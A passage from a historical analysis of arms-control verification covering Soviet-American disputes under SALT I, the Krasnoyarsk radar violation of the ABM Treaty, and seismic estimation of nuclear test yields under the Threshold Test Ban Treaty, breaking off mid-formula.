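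The hearing also revealed a weakness in the American count. In 1975 analysts expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark, but the Soviets reported 23. The analysts had noted that one more submarine might have gone to sea but left it out of their estimate. After checking, they concluded that the Soviet figure was correct. The higher number was legal because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers. The notifications agreed in the SCC thus corrected an estimate based on national technical means.

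### The size of new missiles

The most important argument was over the Soviet SS-19 missile. Article II prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ICBMs, which could carry more or larger warheads and so threaten American silos. But the agreement did not define "heavy." The Soviets had refused a limit on missile volume, apparently because they already knew how large their next missile would be.

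On the last day of the talks, the American delegation stated unilaterally that the United States would regard as heavy any missile significantly larger than the Soviet SS-11, the biggest existing light missile. The SS-11 had a volume of about 69 cubic meters. The SS-19, which the Soviets first tested in April 1973 and then began to install in its place, had a volume of about 100 cubic meters.

Both sides had agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but this allowed the volume to grow by more than 15 percent. The volume of a cylinder is proportional to d²h, where d is its diameter and h its depth. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone therefore multiplies the volume by 1.15², or about 1.32, and the same increase in both dimensions multiplies it by 1.15³, or about 1.52. Paul Nitze, a member of the negotiating team, maintained that the negotiators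 had meant to allow the increase in only one dimension. SALT II settled the question by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent, whichever dimension changed.

American intelligence never found that the Soviets had enlarged the silos beyond the 15 percent allowed. Graybeal said the rule kept the much larger SS-9 out of the silos built for the SS-11, but that nobody working on it at the time should have thought it would stop the SS-19.

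The United States raised the SS-19 in the SCC in early 1975. Measuring the missile accurately had taken time, and officials had disagreed about how to approach the question. The State Department accepted that the missile did not violate the agreement. The two sides moved the discussion to the SALT II talks, where they defined heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver toward its targets.

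### Covers, nets and shelters

During 1974 the Soviets concealed much more of their work on strategic weapons. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes canvas covers and planking over parts of a submarine yard on the Kola Peninsula. The Soviets said this was a standard practice that predated the agreement. If so, it would be legal under the exception in Article V.

Washington told Moscow that the concealment did not yet prevent verification but might if it spread. By early 1975 the State Department no longer saw an "expanding pattern" of concealment. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that this wording did not rule out that the existing covers had stayed in place. Another critical paper, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, refers to a "massive" Soviet camouflage and concealment effort since 1972.

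In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviets were converting. A net could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to the net but later removed it.

The Soviets similarly complained that the shelters American crews put up over Minuteman silos were deliberate concealment. The crews used them to keep out the weather while they worked on the missiles. Until 1972 the shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973 the crews used prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

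The United States insisted the shelters were legal but cut their size by almost half in 1977. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still obstructed their satellites, and later added that the shelters made it harder to tell single-warhead Minutemen from those with several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

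Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint. It was also awkward for Washington's case, because the large shelters came into use after the signing and were therefore harder to defend as a current practice than the covers in Soviet shipyards were. No one established that either country used its shelters or covers to hide a violation. Both disputes over silos ended when the country that owned the silos removed the covers without admitting fault.

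The Soviets also asked about 177 American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. Buchheim conceded that some remained substantially intact, and that the United States had not dismantled them as rigorously as it expected the Soviets to dismantle theirs. The government had sold a number of the silos, and one in Idaho held pesticides. The American side supplied details of the launchers' condition, and SALT II formally excluded them. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the matter to balance American complaints with one of their own. He observed that the Soviets could read the property records or drive up and look, which American officials could not do in the Soviet Union.

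### Did the Soviets cheat?

Laird thought there was "incontrovertible" evidence that the Soviets had repeatedly and flagrantly broken their treaties. In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), Jake Garn, a Republican senator from Utah and a congressional adviser to the SALT II negotiations, accused American officials of keeping the evidence from the public.

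The Heritage Foundation argued more carefully that the Soviets exploited every vague phrase and that small infractions showed how they would treat the next agreement. For example, intelligence sources counted 64 modern Soviet submarines at sea in 1978, two more than the limit. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet begun sea trials. The paper also quotes the defense analyst Colin Gray, who wrote that the SS-19 missile violated only "a unilateral American understanding" of what a light ICBM was.

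According to the press report *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance acknowledged in the 1978 summary that the Soviets had used the loopholes in SALT I, but concluded that there had been no clear-cut violations. Buchheim told the Senate that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. Buchheim and Graybeal were defending a process they had run, during a campaign to ratify SALT II, and their critics were trying to defeat that treaty.

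The two camps agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether a state is complying if it keeps to the text of an agreement while ignoring its purpose. Graybeal dismissed the "spirit of the agreement" as an American invention that meant little to the Soviets. He had a point, since the Soviets had openly refused to accept the American definition of a heavy missile. But American officials were partly to blame, because they had given Congress the impression in 1972 that the agreement would keep Soviet missiles small. When the SS-19 appeared, members complained that it violated the agreement "as presented to Congress."

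The defenders have the better argument on the numerical limits, which covered what satellites could count. But the critics are right that these limits did little to restrain Soviet military power, because the Soviets could improve the missiles inside the permitted silos.

### The SALT II charges

SALT II regulated more of a missile's characteristics than SALT I had, and disputes became harder to settle. One was over telemetry, the signals a missile transmits during a test. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. In 1984 the Reagan administration charged that Soviet encryption broke this rule. The Soviets denied it and asked which signals the Americans needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept.

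The negotiators had deliberately left the rule vague. Graybeal had argued in 1979 that a precise definition would reveal American methods and invite the Soviets to design around it, while general language would leave the United States free to challenge whatever it disliked. The United States did challenge Soviet encryption, but because the rule was vague, it had no agreed test for proving a violation.

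The other main charge was that the SS-25 was a second new type of ICBM, when SALT II allowed each side only one. The treaty counted a missile as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent in characteristics such as length, diameter or throw-weight. The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their new type and described the SS-25 as a modernized SS-13. The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was too high for that, but the Soviets disputed the American figure for the SS-13. Satellites could count SS-13 silos, but throw-weight had to be worked out from test data, which the Soviets were encrypting. The Soviets never admitted either violation.

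As the dispute went on, the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* recommended that the United States observe the treaty only if it could respond in proportion to Soviet violations, for instance by deploying more Minuteman III missiles. President Reagan went further in May 1986, announcing that the SALT limits would no longer determine American forces. That November, the United States exceeded a SALT II ceiling by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles.

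### The five questions

The Interim Agreement limited fixed launchers on land and launchers on submarines, both of which satellites could see. Almost everything it left out, such as stored missiles and warheads, was hard to count from outside.

The one established violation was the Soviets' late dismantling of 41 launchers, which they admitted. The extra silos turned out to be legal. The SS-19 was inconsistent with an American statement that the Soviets had never accepted, and the arguments over covers and shelters were about what counted as deliberate concealment.

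The detection lag for the established violation was effectively zero, because the United States noticed the delay as it developed and the Soviets admitted it before receiving a complaint. The lag for the disputed activities was up to about two years, but this overstates how long the satellites took to detect them, because part of that time went to debate in Washington. The comparable lag under the Biological Weapons Convention was about five years.

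The dismantling dispute ended with a return to compliance, though the exact date is uncertain. Most other disputes under the Interim Agreement ended with an explanation, a change of practice or a clearer rule in SALT II. The SCC did not resolve the later charges about encryption and the SS-25.

The agreement lasted almost nine years beyond its five-year term. The United States then abandoned it, citing the Soviet military buildup and Soviet violations of other agreements. The reason was not that the Soviets had secretly built more launchers than the agreement allowed.

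## The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The other half of SALT I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defenses against long-range missiles. It had no expiry date and was in force from October 1972 to June 2002. As under the Interim Agreement, each side monitored the other from outside and had no right to inspect. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviets were building a large radar in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years before admitting it.

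### Why the treaty covered radars

The negotiators limited missile defenses because they expected each side to answer the other's interceptors with more warheads. The United States had already decided to put several warheads on each missile, partly because of a rudimentary Soviet defense system of the 1960s.

The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow. The Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota but deactivated the system there in 1976, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. The treaty also barred both countries from defending their whole territory or preparing a base for such a defense.

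Satellites could count the launchers at a known site, but not the interceptors in a factory or warehouse. A country might therefore stockpile interceptors and deploy them quickly. It could not do the same with the large phased-array radars that a nationwide defense would need to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors, because each radar took years to build. These radars have a flat face of fixed antennas and steer their beams electronically, so they can track many objects at once. If the treaty kept them out of the interior, each side would have years of warning that the other was preparing a nationwide defense.

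Both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, so the treaty separated the two uses by location. Under Article VI(b), any new early-warning radar had to stand "along the periphery" of the country's territory and face outward. From there it could detect approaching missiles but not track them once they had passed overhead.

The treaty restricted where early-warning radars could stand and which way they could face. It exempted large phased-array radars if their purpose was to track objects in space, and these could be built anywhere.

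### The site at Abalakovo

By the late 1970s, the Soviet early-warning network had a gap toward the northeast. To close it legally, the Soviets would have had to build one or perhaps two radars in northeastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes and at much greater cost. They instead chose Abalakovo, a small town north of Krasnoyarsk. Podvig and Woolf conclude that they chose the site for convenience, which apparently mattered more to the Soviet authorities than compliance.

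The radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced away from it, across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. It would have given about six minutes' less warning of an attack than a radar on the northeastern coast.

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983. Analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years and that planning had begun at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985). The Soviets must therefore have planned it while negotiating SALT II, as President Reagan later complained in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987).

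The newspaper's explanation for the late detection, cloud and the long Arctic night, does not convincingly account for a delay of years. Abalakovo is well south of the Arctic Circle, at about the latitude of northern Scotland, and the clouds would have cleared at times. Analysts had trusted their satellites since 1968 to reveal any new missile complex, yet they missed a pair of buildings at least ten stories high, even though their cameras had since improved. A more likely explanation is that nobody was looking for an early-warning radar so far inland, but the published accounts do not settle the question.

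### The space-tracking explanation

The United States took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to stop construction until the two sides had resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless." The exchange became public when Gertz (1985) reported on a leaked secret document in the Washington Times article *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*.

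Starodubov said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal. He said it would follow Soviet manned spacecraft and help check whether other countries were keeping their commitments in space.

The American rebuttal relied on features of the radar that analysts could observe from outside. Reagan's instructions for a later treaty review, *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), set it out in detail:

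- The face of the radar pointed toward the horizon, where an early-warning radar first sees a missile. A radar designed to watch space would point higher.
- It closely resembled other radars that the Soviets themselves had described as early-warning radars.
- It filled a major gap in the Soviet warning network.
- It could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed.
- It could sometimes have tracked satellites in medium or high orbits, but other Soviet radars did this better.

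Some American experts nevertheless reportedly accepted the Soviet explanation (Gelb, 1985, *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, New York Times). The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and dropped the qualification in February 1985.

At least one Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, agreed with the Americans. Katayev worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, and in a reference note of December 24, 1986, he wrote that the construction "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because the antenna faced the interior of the country to cover the northeast (Katayev 1986). He added that Moscow had given the Americans numerous explanations involving space, which they disputed. The note, written almost three years before the public admission, shows that the denial did not rest on a different understanding of the rule.

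The Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking relied on the only part of the rule that depended on purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, such claims had been hard to disprove from outside. But a radar's tilt and position limit what it can do, so the United States could refute the Soviet explanation without entering the building.

### Was it part of a missile defense?

The radar's legality was a separate question from the danger it posed. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called radars of this type the foundation of any territorial defense. Twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the site was near many Soviet missile fields and that the Soviets had given up six minutes of warning to put the radar there. The senators considered this strong evidence that the radar was meant to direct interceptors.

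CIA analysts were less sure. Analyst Lawrence Gershwin testified that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would guide interceptors, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to build a nationwide defense. Robert Gates, then deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that his analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for missile defense. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that they were large, fixed and "potentially quite vulnerable," and that nuclear explosions could black them out. The press report *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* cites government aides and specialists who saw no evidence that the Soviets had designed the radar to assist a missile defense.

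The technical details support the doubters. The radar was to work at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars for directing interceptors. Low-frequency radars are good at detecting missiles at long range, but they track them less accurately and are easier to black out. The six minutes are weak evidence, since a government trying to save money on a remote site would have lost them too.

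At Krasnoyarsk the Soviets violated the text of the treaty but probably did little damage to its purpose, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in the dispute over the SS-19 missile.

### The charge and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar, Reagan announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its goal was a defense of the whole United States, which the treaty prohibited. In October 1985 his administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty that would allow tests of some space-based defenses, such as lasers. The Soviets and many members of Congress rejected this interpretation.

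A Soviet violation was useful in this debate because it weakened the argument that the United States should hold back its own program for the sake of the treaty. Podvig and Woolf say the accusation helped the administration answer SDI's opponents and was part of a larger effort to put pressure on Moscow.

The administration's own documents support some of this. In Directive 313, it told the American delegation to demand that the Soviets correct their violations, but also to reject any wording that suggested the treaty was working effectively. Soviet officials had some reason to doubt that the United States wanted to save the treaty, but that did not make the charge false. According to a report to Congress published by the Reagan Library (1987), the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 in May 1987 to recognize the radar as a violation. Those 416 members must have included many critics of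 SDI.

### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets, in turn, complained about the United States replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and at Fylingdales Moor, in Britain, with large phased-array radars. Both sites were outside American territory. In October 1985 Moscow offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington gave up the two replacements.

Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and three other senior officials repeated the complaint in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a memorandum for the Soviet leadership dated November 21, 1987. They suggested that all three radars be mothballed and that both sides drop their claims. As a last resort, they were willing to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. They did not acknowledge a violation, although Katayev had done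 so in his note eleven months earlier.

The United States argued in its defense that Article VI(b) restricted only radars deployed "in the future." Thule and Fylingdales had been early-warning sites before 1972, and the treaty did not explicitly prohibit modernizing them. In this view, the treaty protected the sites as well as the equipment on them at the time. American officials added that the Soviets claimed the same right for their own old radars.

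Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit, because the treaty was unclear about whether an entirely new type of radar at an old site counted as a new deployment. But the comparison with Krasnoyarsk was weak. The replacement radars in Greenland and Britain could not track warheads over the United States, so they did not create the danger that the rule was meant to prevent. The United States refused every proposal to trade them, and no one established that they violated the treaty.

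### The visit of September 1987

In September 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit Krasnoyarsk, although the treaty gave the United States no right to inspect it. The visitors and their technical advisers filmed the interiors, which were empty. The buildings had ordinary windows on most floors, depended on outside power and had no protection against a nuclear blast or the electrical surge that follows one.

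Podvig and Woolf call the results inconclusive. The delegation largely agreed that the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defense, which supported the CIA's doubters. It also confirmed that the radar's location and orientation conflicted with the treaty and questioned whether the radar would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives in the SCC had to concede this last point.

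The visit provided new evidence about the radar's military value but added little to the case that it was illegal. That case depended only on the radar's position, direction and type, which the United States had already learned from satellite images. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, satellite images had left the main question unresolved.

A month after the visit, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped construction. The outside of the radar was already finished. Reagan had reported in March that it had appeared complete in 1986.

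### The debate over a material breach

The United States then had to decide how to respond to a violation it had proved but could not end. Under the law of treaties, a party may suspend a treaty in whole or in part after a material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* set out the choices for Reagan before a meeting on July 6, 1988.

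Officials from all the agencies agreed that the rule on radars was essential. Most thought Krasnoyarsk qualified as a material breach because the completed construction had already used up some of the warning time the rule protected. Others pointed out that the United States had known about the radar for years and had already called it a significant violation. The Soviets also seemed to have stopped work and had hinted that they might take the radar down as part of a new treaty.

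Supporters of a declaration considered it the only honest course. They argued that if the administration would not act on so clear a violation, its successors would be unlikely to act on a less obvious one. Opponents replied that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and that a declaration without a response might look weak. They also argued that it might alarm Congress into passing laws to keep the United States within the treaty, which could restrict SDI.

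*Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the agencies split three to two in favor of a declaration. The Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that as long as the buildings stood, the Soviets could quickly equip them. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a declaration, warning that if the treaty ended, the Soviet Union could build a national missile defense relatively quickly, while the United States had no project ready that the treaty prohibited.

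Reagan compromised by postponing a declaration, ordering a study of possible responses, and making the radar the main topic of the treaty's third five-year review.

### The review conference

The two delegations met in Geneva from August 24 to 31, 1988. The United States wanted the Soviets to demolish the buildings and blow up the foundations. Removing the equipment would not be enough, because the Soviets could put it back, and the United States would again lose the years of warning that the rule was meant to provide.

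An *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the government's collection of diplomatic documents, reproduces the daily reports to the White House. At a private lunch before the formal sessions, the Soviet representative, Viktor Karpov, told the head of the American delegation, William Burns, that Moscow recognized the radar was in the wrong place. He suggested fitting baffles to limit the beam to space tracking and letting American inspectors confirm the change. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said the Soviets might have to destroy the radar to avoid damaging relations.

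Karpov was not authorized to promise this. On August 30 he told Burns that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar. He informally proposed that the two countries run it together as a station for tracking objects in deep space. Washington rejected this too, because the buildings would remain. He had also wanted a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty, and the Americans would not sign one while the radar stood. The conference ended without an agreement.

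The Soviets kept looking for a way to keep the site. In September Gorbachev offered to turn it into an international center for space research. In December he said it was being "dismantled," but according to another note in Foreign Relations of the United States, White House officials told President-elect George H. W. Bush that this seemed to be nothing new. In May 1989 Moscow reportedly offered to take down the entire radar if Washington returned to the original interpretation of the treaty. The Bush administration refused the condition.

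In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed in a letter to Bush to dismantle the radar, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, confirmed that there were no conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported that the Soviets were possibly preparing to dismantle the radar but had not yet started.

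### Did monitoring work?

National technical means arguably succeeded. American analysts expected the radar to begin operating in 1987 or 1988, so the satellite found it four or five years before it could have been useful. Even then, a nationwide defense would have needed many more interceptors than the treaty allowed. Detection that early meets the standard that Nitze later defended for the INF Treaty. The images were also strong enough evidence to persuade the House of Representatives unanimously, and the Soviets eventually gave up the radar.

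The record looks worse judged by the purpose of Article VI(b), which was to give early warning. The satellites missed the first several years of construction, and the Soviets finished the exterior while their diplomats were disputing the charge. If the radar had been the start of a nationwide defense, the United States would have spent most of its remaining time arguing. It could have built weapons to offset the radar but never did, largely because few officials thought the radar had yet harmed American security.

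The six-year delay between charge and remedy was a political failure, not a technical one. The United States had most of its evidence in 1983, and Katayev's note shows that a Soviet official accepted the essential point by 1986. By 1989, the Soviet leadership's goals had changed. Gorbachev was seeking deep cuts in long-range missiles under START, and American officials had told Moscow that it would be difficult to conclude that treaty or get it through the Senate while the radar remained. Podvig and Woolf consider both governments' commitment to arms control the main reason for the outcome. American restraint also helped, because Moscow would have had little reason to demolish the radar if Washington had left the treaty in 1988.

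Politics could not have produced this result without clear evidence, though. The two governments agreed on what stood at Abalakovo and which way it faced, and argued only about what the treaty allowed. In the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, they never agreed on the basic facts. The most reasonable conclusion is that the satellites established the violation, late but in time, and that Soviet interest in another treaty determined when it ended.

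### Smaller disputes under the treaty

Before Krasnoyarsk, the United States had complained about another Soviet radar. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed the Soviets operating an air-defense radar during tests of anti-missile interceptors. The treaty prohibited testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. The Soviets stopped soon after the United States raised the matter in the SCC, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition.

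In 1987 the Soviets dismantled some anti-missile radars at a test range and moved parts of them to an electronics plant at Gomel, in Belarus. The Reagan administration called this an illegal deployment, partly because the Soviets had built a base there for one of the radars. Moscow said the parts were for civilian use and invited American inspectors, who found the radars in pieces. The Soviets later destroyed the parts but continued to deny a violation. The charge was weak, since the Soviets had not reassembled the radars. The inspection did not settle the argument because the two sides disagreed about the meaning of "deployment" rather than about what was at the plant.

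### The American withdrawal

The treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, with Russia taking its place as the other party. By the late 1990s Washington was more worried about attacks by smaller countries with a few missiles. In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed amendments to permit a limited national missile defense based in Alaska, but Russia did not accept them.

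President George W. Bush wanted to be free of the treaty. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group reported that some planned tests could violate it, but senior officials said the United States would postpone or change the tests rather than break its obligations. On December 13, 2001, Bush announced the United States would withdraw. Article XV allowed this on six months' notice if a party decided extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002.

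Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was withdrawing from START II, a 1993 agreement on long-range missiles that had never come into force.

Bush withdrew from the treaty because it prohibited defenses that the United States now wanted to build. He did not withdraw because Russia was cheating or because American satellites could no longer monitor compliance, so better monitoring would not have saved the treaty.

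Russia has since built a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, close to the old site at Abalakovo. The location is legal now that the ABM Treaty is no longer in force. *Early warning*, a survey of Russia's warning network, lists the radar as operational in 2026.

### The five questions

The ABM Treaty limited interceptors, launchers and radars. Satellites could detect launchers and large radars, but not stored interceptors. The treaty made this gap less dangerous by restricting the radars, which were the slowest part of a defense to build.

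The Krasnoyarsk radar is an established violation because the Soviet foreign minister admitted it. The charges about Gomel and the Soviet complaints about Thule and Fylingdales remained disputed.

The Krasnoyarsk radar went undetected for several years, probably at least three, until a satellite found the site in July 1983. The United States raised the matter within months. The Soviets stopped construction about four years after the charge and agreed to dismantle the radar after about six.

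The dispute ended with a Soviet commitment to return to compliance, without any American concession on the treaty itself.

The treaty remained in force for almost thirteen years after that commitment. The United States then withdrew under the treaty's terms, for reasons unrelated to Soviet or Russian violations.

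## Limits on nuclear tests: measuring explosions from a distance

Under SALT I, analysts could count silos and work out which way a radar faced. Satellites cannot photograph the size of an underground nuclear explosion, so to check compliance with a limit on it, the other side has to estimate the size from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away. From 1981 to 1990 the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of such a limit, largely because of an error in its own estimates.

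### The partial ban of 1963

Washington and Moscow first tried to ban all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, to check whether tremors were earthquakes or secret explosions. The two governments never agreed on a number. In August 1963 they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only ones that had seemed to require inspections.

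They had also disagreed about how to read a seismic signal. In March 1960 Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of conventional explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan. The Soviet delegation told the negotiators that the signal was as strong as that of a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Albert Latter, an American who had helped write the first article on muffling underground tests, did not accept this because the Soviets had given no confirming details. In *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) consider the Soviet figure understandable, since seismologists now know that the same explosion sends a weaker signal from Nevada than from Central Asia. This difference caused most of the trouble in the 1980s.

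### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield, or energy release, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace the 150-kiloton limit to bargaining inside the American government. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the proposal to 150, because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three limits, and the highest interfered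 least with American weapons programs.

The limit took effect at the end of March 1976. Before then, both countries could test large warheads for their next generation of missiles, and American tests had yields two to seven times the future limit. Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

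The treaty required each side to confine its tests to declared sites and to give the other the yields of two past or new explosions from each geologically distinct area. Seismologists could have used these yields to calibrate their estimates. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and the United States did not ratify. President Carter wanted a complete ban and feared that Senate opponents would attach conditions to the smaller treaty that would block the complete ban. President Reagan opposed further limits on testing and said that the treaty could not be verified. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe the limit anyway. The Americans received no calibration data until June 1988.

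### From a seismic wave to a yield

Analysts estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure the P waves, the fastest seismic waves, which pass through the body of the Earth much as sound passes through air. From the height and period of the wave at many stations they calculate an average magnitude. They then convert this into a yield with an equation fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = a + b log₁₀(Y)

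Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants for a particular test site. The American government kept its own constants secret, but later research has produced public ones. Khalturin and colleagues give a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for Nevada.

The constants differ because the rock deep below the two sites is different. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Semipalatinsk stands on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. In the 1970s the United States knew the yields only of its own tests and some French tests in the Sahara, where the ground also weakens the waves. An analyst who applied the Nevada equation to a Soviet test without a correction would therefore overestimate its yield.

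Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that the rock at the Soviet site raises the magnitude by 0.35. A test of exactly 150 kilotons then appears to have a yield of

150 × 10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons

The equation for Semipalatinsk gives a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada equation converts to about 470 kilotons. A country could therefore comply fully with the 150-kiloton limit and appear to have tested at about three times the limit.

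The United States had reason to expect this. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island, where the ground also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada equation gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### The "likely" violations

Soon after the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. They recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

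Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the government's correction at 0.2 magnitude units, although evidence available in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. With a correction of 0.2, a 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 240 kilotons if the true difference was 0.35, and about 320 kilotons if it was 0.45.

The Reagan administration made the charge public in January 1984, when it told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely" violation, and it repeated the charge in later reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) called the evidence "shaky at best" and advised the government to ratify the treaty to obtain the missing data. The newsletter's advice on testing was sound, though it mistook the Krasnoyarsk radar for part of an anti-satellite system.

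Seismologists' most direct check on the correction was to use Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet tests. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times higher. The two estimates agreed with a correction of about 0.35 for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The travel times of P waves, which are independent evidence, also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, likewise concluded that estimates of Soviet yields had generally been too high.

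Even with these corrections, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the largest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978, with an average of about 175, so the Soviets may have slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. But an error of only 0.05 magnitude units would account for the difference between 150 and 175 kilotons, and Ringdal (1989) found a difference of 0.13 units between two explosions in different parts of the Soviet site. Seismic data of this quality could rule out a program of 300-kiloton tests but could not distinguish a test at the limit from one slightly above it.

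Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods gave central estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. All the estimates for both countries fell within the scatter expected if every test was at or below 150 kilotons. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious wish to excuse the Soviets, also found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

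### What a factor of two means

The argument about geology concerned a systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. The estimates also have random error, which officials described in a way that made the treaty look worse than it was.

American estimates were said to be accurate to within a "factor of 2," meaning that if a country explodes exactly 150 kilotons, 95 percent of the estimates will lie between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300, and that violations of that size would matter because most Soviet land-based long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons.

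Van der Vink and Paine answer that a country that cheated could not rely on measurement error to hide the violation. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or less, and about the same chance of appearing to exceed 600. Each further test adds to the risk of detection. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the same factor-of-2 uncertainty as adequate because they expected to detect a sustained series of illegal tests and thought that one undetected test would bring little military advantage.

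Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K/√Z)

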